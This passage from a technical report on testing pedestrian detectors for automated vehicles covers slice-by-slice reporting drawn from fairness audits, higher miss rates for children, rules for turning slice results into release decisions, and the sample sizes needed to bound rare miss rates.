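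Asking the models to write out their reasoning raised the share of cases that they wrongly placed below the lowest safety level, a dangerous error, from 14.9% to 41.0%. All the cases concerned cars that accelerate unexpectedly, so the result is only indirect evidence about perception slices, but it is a good reason to have safety engineers set the weights.

Those engineers should estimate exposure from the ODD, not the test data. Hüger gave blur and glare lower weights partly because they were uncommon in the 1,000 frames. This can perpetuate a gap in the data, because a condition that is rare in the pool gets a low weight and then loses its few frames in the ranking. For future work, Hüger suggests adding a quota for each slice and a random control group. Even a quota of three frames per slice would have kept all the glare frames in the test.

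## Reporting results group by group, as fairness audits do

The people who approve a release need to see the score for each slice, not only an average. Researchers in algorithmic fairness study whether software works equally well for different groups of people. They report a separate score for each group, which they call disaggregated evaluation.

### Gender Shades

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial products that predict a person's gender from a face photo. Existing face collections contained few darker-skinned women, so they built a test set from official photos of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist rated each face on the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types by how it reacts to the sun. The researchers called the first three types lighter and the other three darker.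 The table gives the error rates.

| Group | Share of test set | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

IBM's total is a weighted sum like the one in the first section. Darker-skinned women make up 21% of the test set but account for 61% of IBM's errors. (The group rates for Face++ combine to 9.2%, a little below the published total.)

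Splitting the results by one property at a time would have hidden much of the problem. IBM's error rate was 20.3% for all women and 22.4% for all darker-skinned people, but 34.7% for darker-skinned women. A pedestrian detector could likewise do fairly well on children overall and in night scenes overall, but fail on children at night.

The European photos tended to be higher quality, which could have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison on the 437 South Africans, whose photos were more consistent. Error rates for darker-skinned women were still 23.8% to 36.0%, and no other group's rate exceeded 5.7%. This makes photo quality an unlikely main cause, although the subset had only about 27 lighter-skinned women. The cause may also be something correlated with skin tone, such as hairstyles that were uncommon in the training data.

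### What the vendors did

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the products in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions, and the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for this group. Amazon's overall error rate was only 8.7%, lower than IBM's in the first audit.

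This suggests that publishing results by group pushed the three named companies to fix the problem. But the comparison involves only five companies, and some of the improvement may be specific to a test set those three already knew about.

The effects went beyond software updates. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) reports that one of the three companies gave up face-based AI and another stopped selling face recognition to US police departments. In 2022, Microsoft stopped offering new customers software that infers gender or age from a face. Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* cites the risk of stereotyping and discrimination. A vehicle developer can't stop detecting children, though it can narrow the conditions in which the vehicle is designed to drive itself (the ODD).

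### Model cards and the choices behind a breakdown

Mitchell and colleagues proposed a standard document for such results, the model card, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). It accompanies a trained model and is a page or two long, according to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021). It reports performance by group, by condition and by combinations of the two, and explains why the developers chose those groups. The 2018 paper gave example cards for a smile detector and a classifier for toxic comments.

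The practice has spread widely. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 cards and found that they had a moderate effect on model downloads. Downloads don't show whether a card reports the groups that matter. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) raises the concern that cards serve developers and regulators better than the people a model affects. That concern applies strongly to road vehicles, since pedestrians have no say in which detector a passing car uses.

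Filling in a card requires decisions that can change the result. Barocas and colleagues go through them, and several apply directly to a detector:

- **Who picks the groups.** Developers know the system's parts and intended use. Outsiders have more credibility and may think of groups the developers overlooked, but they can often see only the system's outputs.
- **Which part to test.** Testing face identification only on images where software has already found a face leaves out the faces it missed. Tagging slices with the detector under test causes the same problem. A tester can also look further along the chain, as *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) does by examining decisions to give way.
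- **Which data to use.** An existing dataset is cheap but may contain few members of the group. Data from the system's own use reflect real conditions but often lack group labels. Collecting data from volunteers allows consent and better labels, at a higher cost.
- **Whether the test is exploratory or confirmatory.** A confirmatory test starts with a clear hypothesis and accounts for everything else that could affect performance. Barocas and colleagues regard most well-known audits as exploratory. A first pass over dozens of slices is exploratory too, because a few will look bad by chance.

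The choice of metric matters as well, as the research on skin tone illustrates.

### Skin tone and missed pedestrians

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, labelled the skin tone of pedestrians in BDD100K, a set of US driving images. They used only bounding boxes of at least 10,000 pixels because even a single annotator labelled smaller ones inconsistently. This left 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people in the validation set.

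Eight detectors had an average AP of 67.1 for lighter-skinned and 55.9 for darker-skinned people when a detection had to overlap the annotators' box by at least 75%. When the required overlap was 50%, the scores were 92.0 and 91.4. The detectors apparently found both groups about equally well but placed their boxes less precisely around darker-skinned people. A reader who saw only the stricter score might wrongly conclude that the detectors missed many more darker-skinned pedestrians.

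The sample is also small. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the AP for darker-skinned people could be off by 17 points, and that confirming a 5-point gap would take about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people. However, the gap on the stricter score remained when they excluded partly hidden people. The gap reversed in a separate comparison at night, but that comparison included only 15 darker-skinned people.

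Later studies measured detection more directly. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) found average miss rates of 30.2% for lighter-skinned and 29.7% for darker-skinned people. Their skin-tone counts match those of Wilson's training set, so they appear to have taken new measurements on the same people. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports recall of about 0.82 to 0.83 across demographic groups for YOLO11, a newer detector, though not on driving data. Overall, the evidence that detectors miss darker-skinned pedestrians more often is weak.

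### Children and adults

The evidence on children is stronger. In four sets of driving images, Li and colleagues labelled 20,115 people by age, 591 of whom were children. They then measured the miss rates of eight detectors.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 21.4 |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 29.8 |
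| RetinaNet | 14.4% | 44.3% | 30.0 |
| MGAN | 33.6% | 46.5% | 13.0 |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 |
| ALFNet | 36.6% | 53.5% | 16.9 |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 16.6 |
| Average | 23.8% | 43.9% | 20.1 |

Every detector missed children more often than adults, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of 32 combinations of detector and dataset. An earlier audit, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), also found that detectors performed clearly worse on children. The 2025 study by Khoshkdahan and colleagues included four of the same detectors but did not label age, so it doesn't test this finding. The detectors in the table date from 2021 or earlier, and current ones may have lower miss rates.

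The average miss rate for children rose from 41.3% by day to 63.2% at night, although the published percentages imply that the night data included only about 70 children.

In rain, the gap was no longer statistically significant for three of the four pedestrian-specific detectors, and Li and colleagues suggest that rain may slightly reduce the bias. A small sample is a simpler explanation. The average gap was almost the same in rain (21.6 points) as in dry weather (21.3 points), and every miss rate for children in rain is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that the rain data included only 20 children.

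Very large samples cause the opposite problem, because even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. Khoshkdahan and colleagues therefore also report an effect size, which measures how large the difference is regardless of sample size.

### Size, distance and occlusion

Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children partly because their bounding boxes are small, but they did not compare children and adults at equal size or distance. They repeated the test with random subsets of the adults, and the gap remained. But a random subset of adults should have about the same miss rate as the whole group, so this check can't separate the effects of age and size.

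Barocas and colleagues describe three ways to handle such factors. A tester can compare the groups as they occur in real use, hold the other factor constant, or report results at several values of it. For children, the tester would use all recorded encounters, only those at 20 metres, or each distance band in turn. Reporting each band separately gives the clearest results but needs the most data.

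The tester's choice of which factor to hold constant also matters, since a child looks smaller than an adult at the same distance. Comparing them at equal bounding box height helps an engineer find out whether the detector has trouble with children's shape or clothing. For safety, the comparison should be at equal distance, because the car needs as much room to stop for a child as for an adult, and the child's smaller box is part of the hazard.

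*Descriptor* (2026), which presents a thermal-imaging dataset, considers emergency braking from 100 km/h, where the car must detect pedestrians at least 50 metres away. For a child one metre tall, it calculates a threshold of only 16.5 or 23.3 pixels, depending on the sensor.

Occluded, or partly hidden, objects also tend to be farther away. *Occlusion for Free* found that hidden pedestrians were 16.9 metres away on average and visible ones 13.2, so separate results for each distance band are useful. The paper calculates uncertainty by resampling whole people instead of single detections. The interval for its score on recognising heavily hidden people is 0.88 to 0.94 overall, but 0.84 to 0.97 in the nearest band, where there are few such people.

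### A one-page slice report

The example below applies these ideas to an invented detector on a city shuttle with a top speed of 30 km/h. Each person or object counts once, in the frame where its distance is closest to 25 metres, just beyond the 22-metre braking distance from the previous section. This rule keeps the distance roughly equal across slices and stops one long recording from dominating the result. In *PMMA*, for example, one test video contains 7,770 boxes around cane users but only three tracked people.

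The page begins with the software release, the operational design domain (ODD), the confidence threshold and precision, the rule for matching boxes, and who chose the slices. The table follows, with ISO 26262 severity classes and 95% intervals. A later section covers how the intervals are calculated.

| Slice | Definition | Source | Missed | Miss rate (interval) | Severity | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
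| Adult-height pedestrians | Standing height of 1.3 m or more, fully visible | Baseline | 80 of 4,000 | 2.0% (1.6–2.5%) | S3 | Little heavy rain |
| Short pedestrians | Standing height under 1.3 m, fully visible | Published audits | 18 of 300 | 6% (4–9%) | S3 | Few under 0.9 m |
| Partly hidden pedestrians | At least a third hidden by a vehicle | Hazard analysis | 40 of 200 | 20% (15–26%) | S3 | Daytime only |
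| Short, partly hidden pedestrians | Under 1.3 m and at least a third hidden | Combined slices | 7 of 14 | 50% (27–73%) | S3 | All from one street |
| Wheelchair users | Person seated in a wheelchair, fully visible | ODD description | 0 of 40 | 0% (0–9%) | S3 | Test track, daytime only |
| Cargo in lane | Loose object over 20 cm high | Incident records | 12 of 60 | 20% (12–32%) | S1 | No dark objects at night |
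| People lying in the road | Torso on the ground | Hazard analysis | None tested | No result | S3 | No data |

Wheelchair users have the lowest miss rate of any group reported, but the sample includes only 40 of them, so their true rate could be as high as 9%, more than four times the rate for adult-height pedestrians. Short, partly hidden pedestrians have the highest miss rate, but that figure comes from only 14 people on one street, so it is more a reason to collect more data than a reliable estimate.

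The table should also include a row for any slice with no test examples. Software that builds the table from the test data would leave that row out, so the tester has to start from the list of slices.

### Labelling people

Reporting results by group requires someone to label people's age, disability or skin tone, often without their knowledge. Barocas and colleagues point out that a dataset that records group membership can itself be harmful, and that some people may not want such an evaluation at all. Researchers usually can't contact people in existing images to ask. There are also legal risks, as an Illinois law on biometric information has led to many lawsuits over how companies collect and use such data.

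The group labels can also be wrong. Li and colleagues left out disability because annotators could not identify it consistently in vehicle camera images. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled skin type instead of race partly because racial categories differ between countries and each include a wide range of skin tones.

A detector test can often use visible properties in the same way. The example report has a slice for short pedestrians, so nobody has to guess anyone's age. But the slice includes some short adults and leaves out tall children, so the tester shouldn't present its miss rate as the rate for children.

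Recruiting volunteers solves the consent problem but can make the data less realistic. The participants in *PMMA* were graduate students who agreed to be filmed, and an ethics committee approved the study. The students acted out scenes with three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes, but none of them used mobility aids in daily life. Paying people who do use them would cost more but give better evidence.

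Other projects try to make the images less revealing. Ahmed and colleagues blurred the faces in their wheelchair images, and *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* describes an indoor dataset that uses depth data to protect privacy. But depth data alone can't be used to test a detector that relies on colour images. A developer can also limit access to the labels and publish only the totals for each slice. Collecting no labels would protect privacy best, but then nobody could find out whether a detector misses more children than adults.

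### Equal miss rates and acceptable miss rates

Fairness audits usually look for parity, meaning that groups get equal results, but a detector can achieve parity while performing badly for every group. Li and colleagues found that CSP missed 92.2% of lighter-skinned and 92.4% of darker-skinned people in night-time images. CSP also had the smallest gap between children and adults in the table above, yet Faster R-CNN missed a smaller share of children (26.1%) than CSP did of adults (37.7%).

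Rules based on ratios have the same weakness. Under the four-fifths rule from US anti-discrimination law, a success rate for one group that is less than 80% of another's is a warning sign. If the rule were applied to recall, a detector that finds every adult but misses 19% of children would pass.

A safety assessment therefore needs an absolute limit on the miss rate for each slice, based on how severe a miss would be and how often the vehicle meets that slice. These limits also work for slices that aren't people, such as fallen mattresses, which have no comparison group whose miss rate they should match. A higher miss rate may be acceptable for light cargo than for pedestrians.

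Parity between groups is still worth reporting alongside a limit on each group's miss rate. If the limit were 10%, a detector that missed 1% of adults and 9% of children would pass, but its developer should have to explain why it misses children nine times as often. The developer should close that gap by detecting more children, because raising the confidence threshold for adults until the detector missed 9% of them too would produce parity without making any child safer.

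## Turning slice results into a pass or fail decision

Two engineers with the same table of slice results can reach opposite decisions about whether to release the software if they combine the rows differently.

### Four rules that favour four different detectors

The table below gives invented miss rates for four detectors, P to S. Severity is the harm from one miss, in arbitrary units, and the limit is the highest miss rate the developer accepts in each slice. For now, we assume the miss rates are exact.

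| Slice | Share of objects | Severity | Limit | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 70% | 1 | 5% | 5% | 6% | 4% | 2% |
| Adults | 20% | 10 | 2% | 2% | 6% | 4% | 1% |
| Children | 5% | 10 | 2% | 2% | 8% | 4% | 8% |
| Light cargo | 5% | 1 | 20% | 20% | 8% | 10% | 14% |

As in the first section, pₛ is the share of slice s and mₛ its miss rate. Write wₛ for its severity and Lₛ for its limit. The developer could use any of these rules:

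- A limit for each slice: the detector passes if mₛ ≤ Lₛ in every slice.
- The worst-group score: W = max mₛ, the miss rate of the worst slice.
- Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance: the mean miss rate over the worst fraction α of cases. The tester ranks the slices from worst to best and takes a share aₛ from each until the shares add up to α. Then CVaR = (1/α) × Σ aₛmₛ.
- A severity-weighted sum: H = Σ pₛwₛmₛ, the expected harm per object.

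At α = 10%, detector R's CVaR averages the cargo slice (5% of objects) with another 5% of objects from the next-worst slices, which gives (5 × 10% + 5 × 4%) / 10 = 7%.

| Rule | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits exceeded | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Worst slice | 20% | 8% | 10% | 14% |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 12.5% | 8.0% | 7.0% | 11.0% |
| Harm per 100 objects | 9.5 | 20.6 | 13.3 | 8.1 |

Only P passes the limits, but Q has the best worst-group score, R the best CVaR and S the lowest expected harm.

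The worst-group score needs no weights, but it treats a missed box and a missed child alike. Q scores better than P because it finds more cargo, even though it misses four times as many children. Dividing each group's miss rate by that group's limit before taking the maximum fixes this. A detector then passes if its largest ratio is 1 or less. The largest ratio is 1 for P, 2 for R and 4 for Q and S, so of these four, only P passes.

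CVaR equals the overall miss rate when α is 100% and approaches the worst-group score as α shrinks. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, suggest setting α to the size of the smallest group that needs protection. For a dataset on blood thinner doses, this gives 5%, the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over. A tester can also fix an acceptable miss rate and find the smallest α that meets it. If 10% is acceptable, the smallest α for P is 15%, so any combination of slices that makes up at least 15% of the objects has a miss rate of 10% or less.

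A detector can still fail unnoticed on groups much smaller than α. If wheelchair users are 0.1% of the objects, missing all of them adds at most one percentage point to a CVaR with α at 10%. CVaR also needs a miss rate for each kind of object. If it were applied to single objects, which the detector either finds or misses, an overall miss rate of 5% would give a CVaR of 50%, which is only the average divided by α. Li, Namkoong and Xia train a second model to predict the error rate from attributes such as age and race, so they don't have to name slices.

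The severity-weighted sum comes closest to measuring total harm, but gains in one slice can offset losses in another. S has the lowest sum because it misses few cars and adults, although it misses 8% of children. The result also depends on the weights. If a missed child counted as 15 units instead of 10, P would have a lower sum than S, 10.0 compared with 10.1.

Limits seem the best basis for a release decision, because a good result on cars can't make up for missed children. But limits don't rank the detectors that pass, so the severity-weighted sum is useful for that.

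### Severity weights in practice

Published safety scores usually weight single objects instead of slices. *EPSM* multiplies an object's criticality, based mainly on how soon a collision could happen, by the collision's likely severity. When it adds up the misses in a frame, the worst counts 16 times and the second-worst 4 times. On 4,995 frames from simulated crashes, the mean F1 score was 0.974, but the mean object safety score was 0.697 and the lowest was 0.019. The detections came from a statistical sensor model, and every scenario ended in a collision, so the gap is probably wider than in ordinary driving.

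An earlier score in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) also weights objects by factors such as speed, distance and potential damage, and its mean on the same frames was 0.510. On the five-level scale in *EPSM*, 0.510 counts as "bad" and 0.697 as "good", so two reasonable sets of weights lead to different verdicts on the same detections.

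Weights can also contain value judgements that are easy to overlook. *EPSM* estimates severity for pedestrians from accident data, in which older people are more likely to die. If its speeds are in km/h, its formulas give a severity of about 0.51 for a 10-year-old hit at 50 km/h and 0.72 for a 70-year-old. Missing the child therefore lowers the safety score less than missing the 70-year-old. Many people would reject this as a reason to tolerate more missed children, even though it may summarise injury risk fairly.

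### Where worst-group accuracy comes from

Worst-group accuracy became popular through research on distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to perform well on the worst of several possible mixes of data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, considered every mix of a set of named groups. The worst mix then consists entirely of the worst group, so the model's score on that mix is its score on that group.

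Their Waterbirds dataset has photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. A model can therefore do well on average by using the background. The other two tests were recognising hair colour in celebrity photographs (CelebA), where few men are blond, and judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI). The table gives test accuracy after standard training.

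| Dataset | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 65.7% |

On the training data, accuracy was at least 99.9% even in the worst group, so the weakness appeared only on new examples.

*WILDS* (2020) extended this kind of testing to naturally occurring differences, such as those between hospitals or between regions in satellite images. Its datasets were chosen because performance dropped sharply on them, so the gaps it reports are not typical of machine learning in general.

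The gap persists in newer models. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested two widely used vision-language models on Waterbirds without training them for the task. CLIP scored 74.5% on average and 51.3% in the worst group, and SigLIP 2 scored 72.4% and 50.9%. Both worst-group scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Versions trained to ignore the background exceeded 90% in the worst group, so the task is solvable. Making a model bigger is a less reliable remedy. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that larger models generally did better in the worst group, but in one family the accuracy gap grew from 3.9 to 7.3 points.

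### Why the lowest score exaggerates the problem

So far the miss rates have been exact, but real ones are estimated from samples. Suppose a detector has a true recall of 0.95 in each of 20 slices, and the test set has 50 objects in each. No slice is weaker than the others, but some will score lower by chance, and the lowest observed recall will average about 0.89. If the developer required an observed recall of at least 0.90 in every slice, this detector would fail 54% of the time.

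The size of the error depends on the number of slices. With 50 objects per slice, the lowest recall averages 0.91 for 5 slices and 0.86 for 100. A team could therefore improve its worst-group score by testing fewer slices, when a safety assessor would want it to test more. More data reduces the error. With 500 objects in each of the 20 slices, the lowest recall averages about 0.93.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Assessing the Most Vulnerable Subgroup to Type II Diabetes* (2022) describes the same problem in medicine, where researchers who pick the patients with the highest observed risk from a drug overestimate those patients' true risk.

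The worst groups in published audits are often small enough for sampling error to matter. *CIFA* (2026), an audit of face-analysis models, reports an overall accuracy of 92.34% on one dataset and 65.91% in the worst subgroup. A subgroup needs at least 44 faces to produce that score, with 29 classified correctly. If the subgroup is that small, its score could easily be off by 14 points. Chance is very unlikely to explain the whole gap, but may have widened it.

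Measures of the gap between groups have the same bias. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, divided 5,000 simulated people into 5 to 150 groups. All six measures they tested overstated the true differences, and the error grew with the number of groups. A system could appear more unfair across 40 languages than across 15 age bands only because there are more languages.

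They propose measuring the variance between groups and subtracting the part due to sampling:

corrected variance = observed variance − mean of the squared standard errors

In the 20-slice example, the observed recalls would typically have a standard deviation of about 3 points, and on average the correction would remove all of it. The result can indicate whether the slices really differ, but not which one is weak.

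Another option is to average the scores of the few worst groups. In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) chose between versions of a model by the mean of its three worst groups instead of the single worst. With 64 groups, this improved worst-group accuracy on new data in five of six datasets, but with 16 groups it helped in only three. The mean is steadier because it depends less on any one group that scored low by chance, but it's still biased. In the 20-slice example, the three lowest recalls average about 0.90.

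### Why dropping small slices is worse

Researchers often leave out small groups because their scores are noisy. *FOCUS* (2026), which tests models on retinal images, skips a comparison if the smaller group has fewer than 10 cases. *SLAPBench* (2026), a fingerprint benchmark, omits racial groups with six or fewer people. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) leaves out wildlife cameras with fewer than 50 images because a single error could determine the worst score.

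Excluding small slices is reasonable for comparing research methods. In a release decision, it means a slice passes because nobody has tested it properly. Lum and colleagues warn that such exclusions can further marginalise groups that already receive little attention. A minimum of 50 objects would have removed two rows from the previous section's example report, one for the 40 wheelchair users and one for the 14 short, partly hidden pedestrians, half of whom the detector missed.

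A slice that is too small to show that a detector is safe can still be large enough to show a problem and justify a fail decision, as with those 14 pedestrians. If the true miss rate were 10%, a detector would miss seven or more of 14 independent cases only about once in 5,500 tests. These cases all came from one street, however, so they may not be independent.

A release decision needs a third verdict, "not enough data", for slices where the confidence interval includes the limit. The developer can then collect more examples or exclude the condition from the ODD. Treating the slice as a pass would reward the developer for collecting less data.

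### Comparing a release with the one before it

Most decisions concern an update to software already on the road. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a European safety engineering principle called "globally at least as good" (GAMAB), which compares a new system's overall safety with that of existing ones. The paper estimates risk with a severity-weighted sum over all driving scenarios.

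An update can pass such a test and still make one slice much worse. If a developer replaced detector P with S, the overall miss rate would drop from 5.0% to 2.7% and expected harm from 9.5 to 8.1, but the miss rate for children would rise from 2% to 8%. Waymo's school bus defect also arose in an update.

A no-regression rule guards against this. It requires, for every slice, that the new miss rate exceed the old one by no more than a tolerance δₛ:

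new mₛ − old mₛ ≤ δₛ

The limits would also have stopped S, but a slice can get much worse and still stay within its limit. With limits alone, the miss rate for cargo could rise from 8% to 20%.

The rule also produces false alarms. Suppose again that there are 20 slices of 50 objects each, and that the old and new releases both have a true recall of 0.95 in every slice. The table shows how often the rule would block the new release in this case, and how often it would catch a real drop in one slice. Both figures assume that the two releases' misses are unrelated.

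| Extra misses in a slice that block the release | Chance of blocking an equally good release | Chance of catching a slice whose recall fell to 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | Over 99.9% | 94% |
| 4 or more | 66% | 69% |
| 6 or more | 12% | 43% |

With no tolerance, the rule would block nearly every update. If the tolerance were large enough to make false alarms uncommon, the rule would usually pass an update even when a slice's miss rate had tripled.

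Testing both releases on the same objects helps, because they will usually miss many of the same ones. Suppose that, on average, the new release misses one object per slice that the old one found, and finds one that the old one missed. The chance that some slice has four or more extra misses then drops from 66% to about 16%.

An alarm should also start an investigation rather than automatically block the release. If a slice has 50 objects, an engineer can look at every newly missed one in a few minutes. If the cause isn't clear, the team can test that slice again on new recordings, where a drop caused by chance is unlikely to recur.

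Small permitted losses can add up. With a tolerance of 2 points per release, recall in a slice could fall by 10 points over five releases without breaking the rule. The developer should therefore also compare each release with a fixed older one, and keep the absolute limits.

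## How many examples of a rare object a test needs

A detector can pass a slice's miss-rate limit only if the test has enough examples to rule out a higher rate. For a limit of 0.1%, the minimum is about 3,000 examples per slice, which is more than nuScenes has of children, strollers or wheelchair users.

### Tests with no misses

Suppose a developer wants to show that a detector misses at most 0.1% of children. The tester runs it on n independent examples, and it finds every child. A detector with a true miss rate of p would do this with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper bound on the miss rate, the tester finds the value of p at which a perfect result would happen only 5% of the time:

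(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Any higher miss rate would make a perfect result even less likely, so the tester can rule out those rates with 95% confidence. Solving for n gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is very close to −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n examples with no misses, the upper bound is about 3/n. Higher confidence requires more examples. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) calculate in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* that the 3 becomes 9.2 at 99.99% confidence.

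### Tests with some misses

If the detector misses k of the n examples, the tester looks for the value of p at which k or fewer misses would happen only 5% of the time:

Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to k

This is the exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper-Pearson bound. The table shows how many independent examples each limit requires at 95% confidence.

| Misses in the test | Limit of 1% | Limit of 0.1% | Limit of 0.01% |
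|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 | 47,437 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 | 62,956 |
| 5 | 1,049 | 10,511 | 105,128 |

These bounds are one-sided because a release decision depends only on how high the miss rate could be. The earlier example slice report gave two-sided intervals, which have a higher upper end because they split the 5% between both ends. For the 40 wheelchair users with no misses, the one-sided bound is 7.2% and the two-sided one is 8.8%. That report also used an approximate formula, which gave 27–73% for the 7 misses in 14 examples. The exact two-sided interval is 23–77%.

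A developer who collects only the minimum number of examples will often fail the test with a good detector. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 examples without a miss. To raise the chance of passing to about 80%, the developer would need roughly 19,400 examples, with up to 12 misses allowed. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) chooses sample sizes that give a sufficiently good system at least an 80% chance of passing.

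*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives a larger example, in which a developer wants to show with 99.99% confidence that a system misses at most 0.2% of stop signs. The developer has 100,000 representative images of stop signs from German streets. The system passes if it misses fewer than 149 of them, so its observed miss rate must be below 0.15%.

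The tester also has to fix the number of examples in advance. Suppose a team plans for 2,995 examples with no misses, sees one miss, and extends the test to 4,742 examples because the table allows one miss at that size. A detector exactly at the limit would then have a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. Retraining the detector on the missed examples and testing it on the same set again is worse, because the bound holds only if the developers haven't tuned the detector to those examples.

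### Repeated views of the same child

The 2,066 child boxes in nuScenes are too few to show that a detector's miss rate is below 0.1%. Even if none had been used in training, all were independent, and the detector found every one, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 0.145%.

In practice, many of the boxes are repeated views of the same child, about 20 for one who stays in view for ten seconds. Survey statisticians adjust for such repeats by calculating an effective sample size:

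effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of views of each child, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two views of the same child. With 20 views per child and an assumed correlation of 0.5, the effective sample is 2,066 / 10.5, or about 197. The bound rises to 1.5%, ten times as high as before.

| Assumed correlation | Effective sample | Upper bound with no misses |
|---|---|---|
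| 0 | 2,066 | 0.145% |
| 0.1 | 712 | 0.42% |
| 0.5 | 197 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 103 | 2.9% |

The correlation makes a large difference, but we can't estimate it from a test with no misses, because every result is the same. The formula is also only approximate when misses are this rare. The cautious choice is to assume a correlation of 1, which means counting each child once.

Gottschalk and colleagues suggest that two frames probably have little correlation once the car has driven 10 metres between them, although they call this an ad hoc assumption. It may be reasonable for the road scene as a whole, but if a child is 40 metres ahead, both frames can show the same child in the same coat. Images of different children can also be correlated, for instance if the children are all on the same school trip.

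*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) uses the number of failures and how many of them were consecutive to calculate how much confidence a test supports. A run of consecutive misses suggests that the results are correlated, so a tester should record the order of the results as well as the total number of misses.

### From an overall bound to a slice

It's tempting to avoid this work by testing all objects together. But in the weighted sum from the first section, a slice with prevalence q and miss rate m contributes only q × m, so a test that limits the overall miss rate to e limits the slice's miss rate only to:

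m ≤ e / q

Children account for 2,066 of the 1,166,187 boxes in nuScenes, or 0.177%. If a test showed that the detector misses at most 0.1% of all objects, the miss rate for children could still be as high as 0.1 / 0.177, or about 56%, because a random sample of 2,995 boxes would contain only about five children.

To limit the miss rate for children to 0.1% this way, the tester would need to bound the overall miss rate at 0.000177%. That would take about 1.7 million randomly chosen boxes with no misses. A random sample of that size would contain about 2,995 children.

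The same problem arises with data from vehicles in use. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) criticise safety arguments that assume a single failure rate for all conditions. They divide the ODD into situations, such as rain at night with little wind, and keep a separate estimate for each. They weight these estimates by how often each situation occurs to get an overall figure. In their experiment with a detector trained on US driving images, this revealed situations where the detector performed poorly and gaps in the data, both of which the single rate had hidden.

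### Testing many slices at once

Suppose a developer tests 50 slices at 95% confidence. If the true miss rate in every slice were just above its limit, the developer could expect two or three slices to pass by luck. The chance of at least one passing would be 92% if the results were independent.

The usual remedy is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% by the number of slices. With 50 slices, each test may wrongly pass a detector only 0.1% of the time:

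n = ln(0.001) / ln(0.999) = 6,905

Each slice now needs 6,905 examples with no misses instead of 2,995, and the total rises from about 150,000 to 345,000. The number per slice grows slowly as more slices are added, reaching 9,206 for 500 slices. The correction works even if the results are correlated, though it then overestimates how many examples are needed.

A developer who releases the system only when every slice passes does not need the correction, and 2,995 examples per slice are enough. A bad slice has at most a 5% chance of passing, so a system with one has at most a 5% chance of being released, however many other slices there are. The correction matters when each result has its own consequences, such as when a developer approves driving in whichever of 50 conditions passed, or publishes 50 bounds and claims that all of them hold.

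### Choosing examples more efficiently

Targeted collection lowers the cost of finding rare objects. Instead of labelling 1.7 million random boxes, a team can record near schools in the afternoon, or stage scenes with volunteers and child-sized dummies. The team still needs 2,995 examples of children, and they must be about as hard to detect as the children the vehicle will meet. A collection made outside schools in good weather would contain few children at night.

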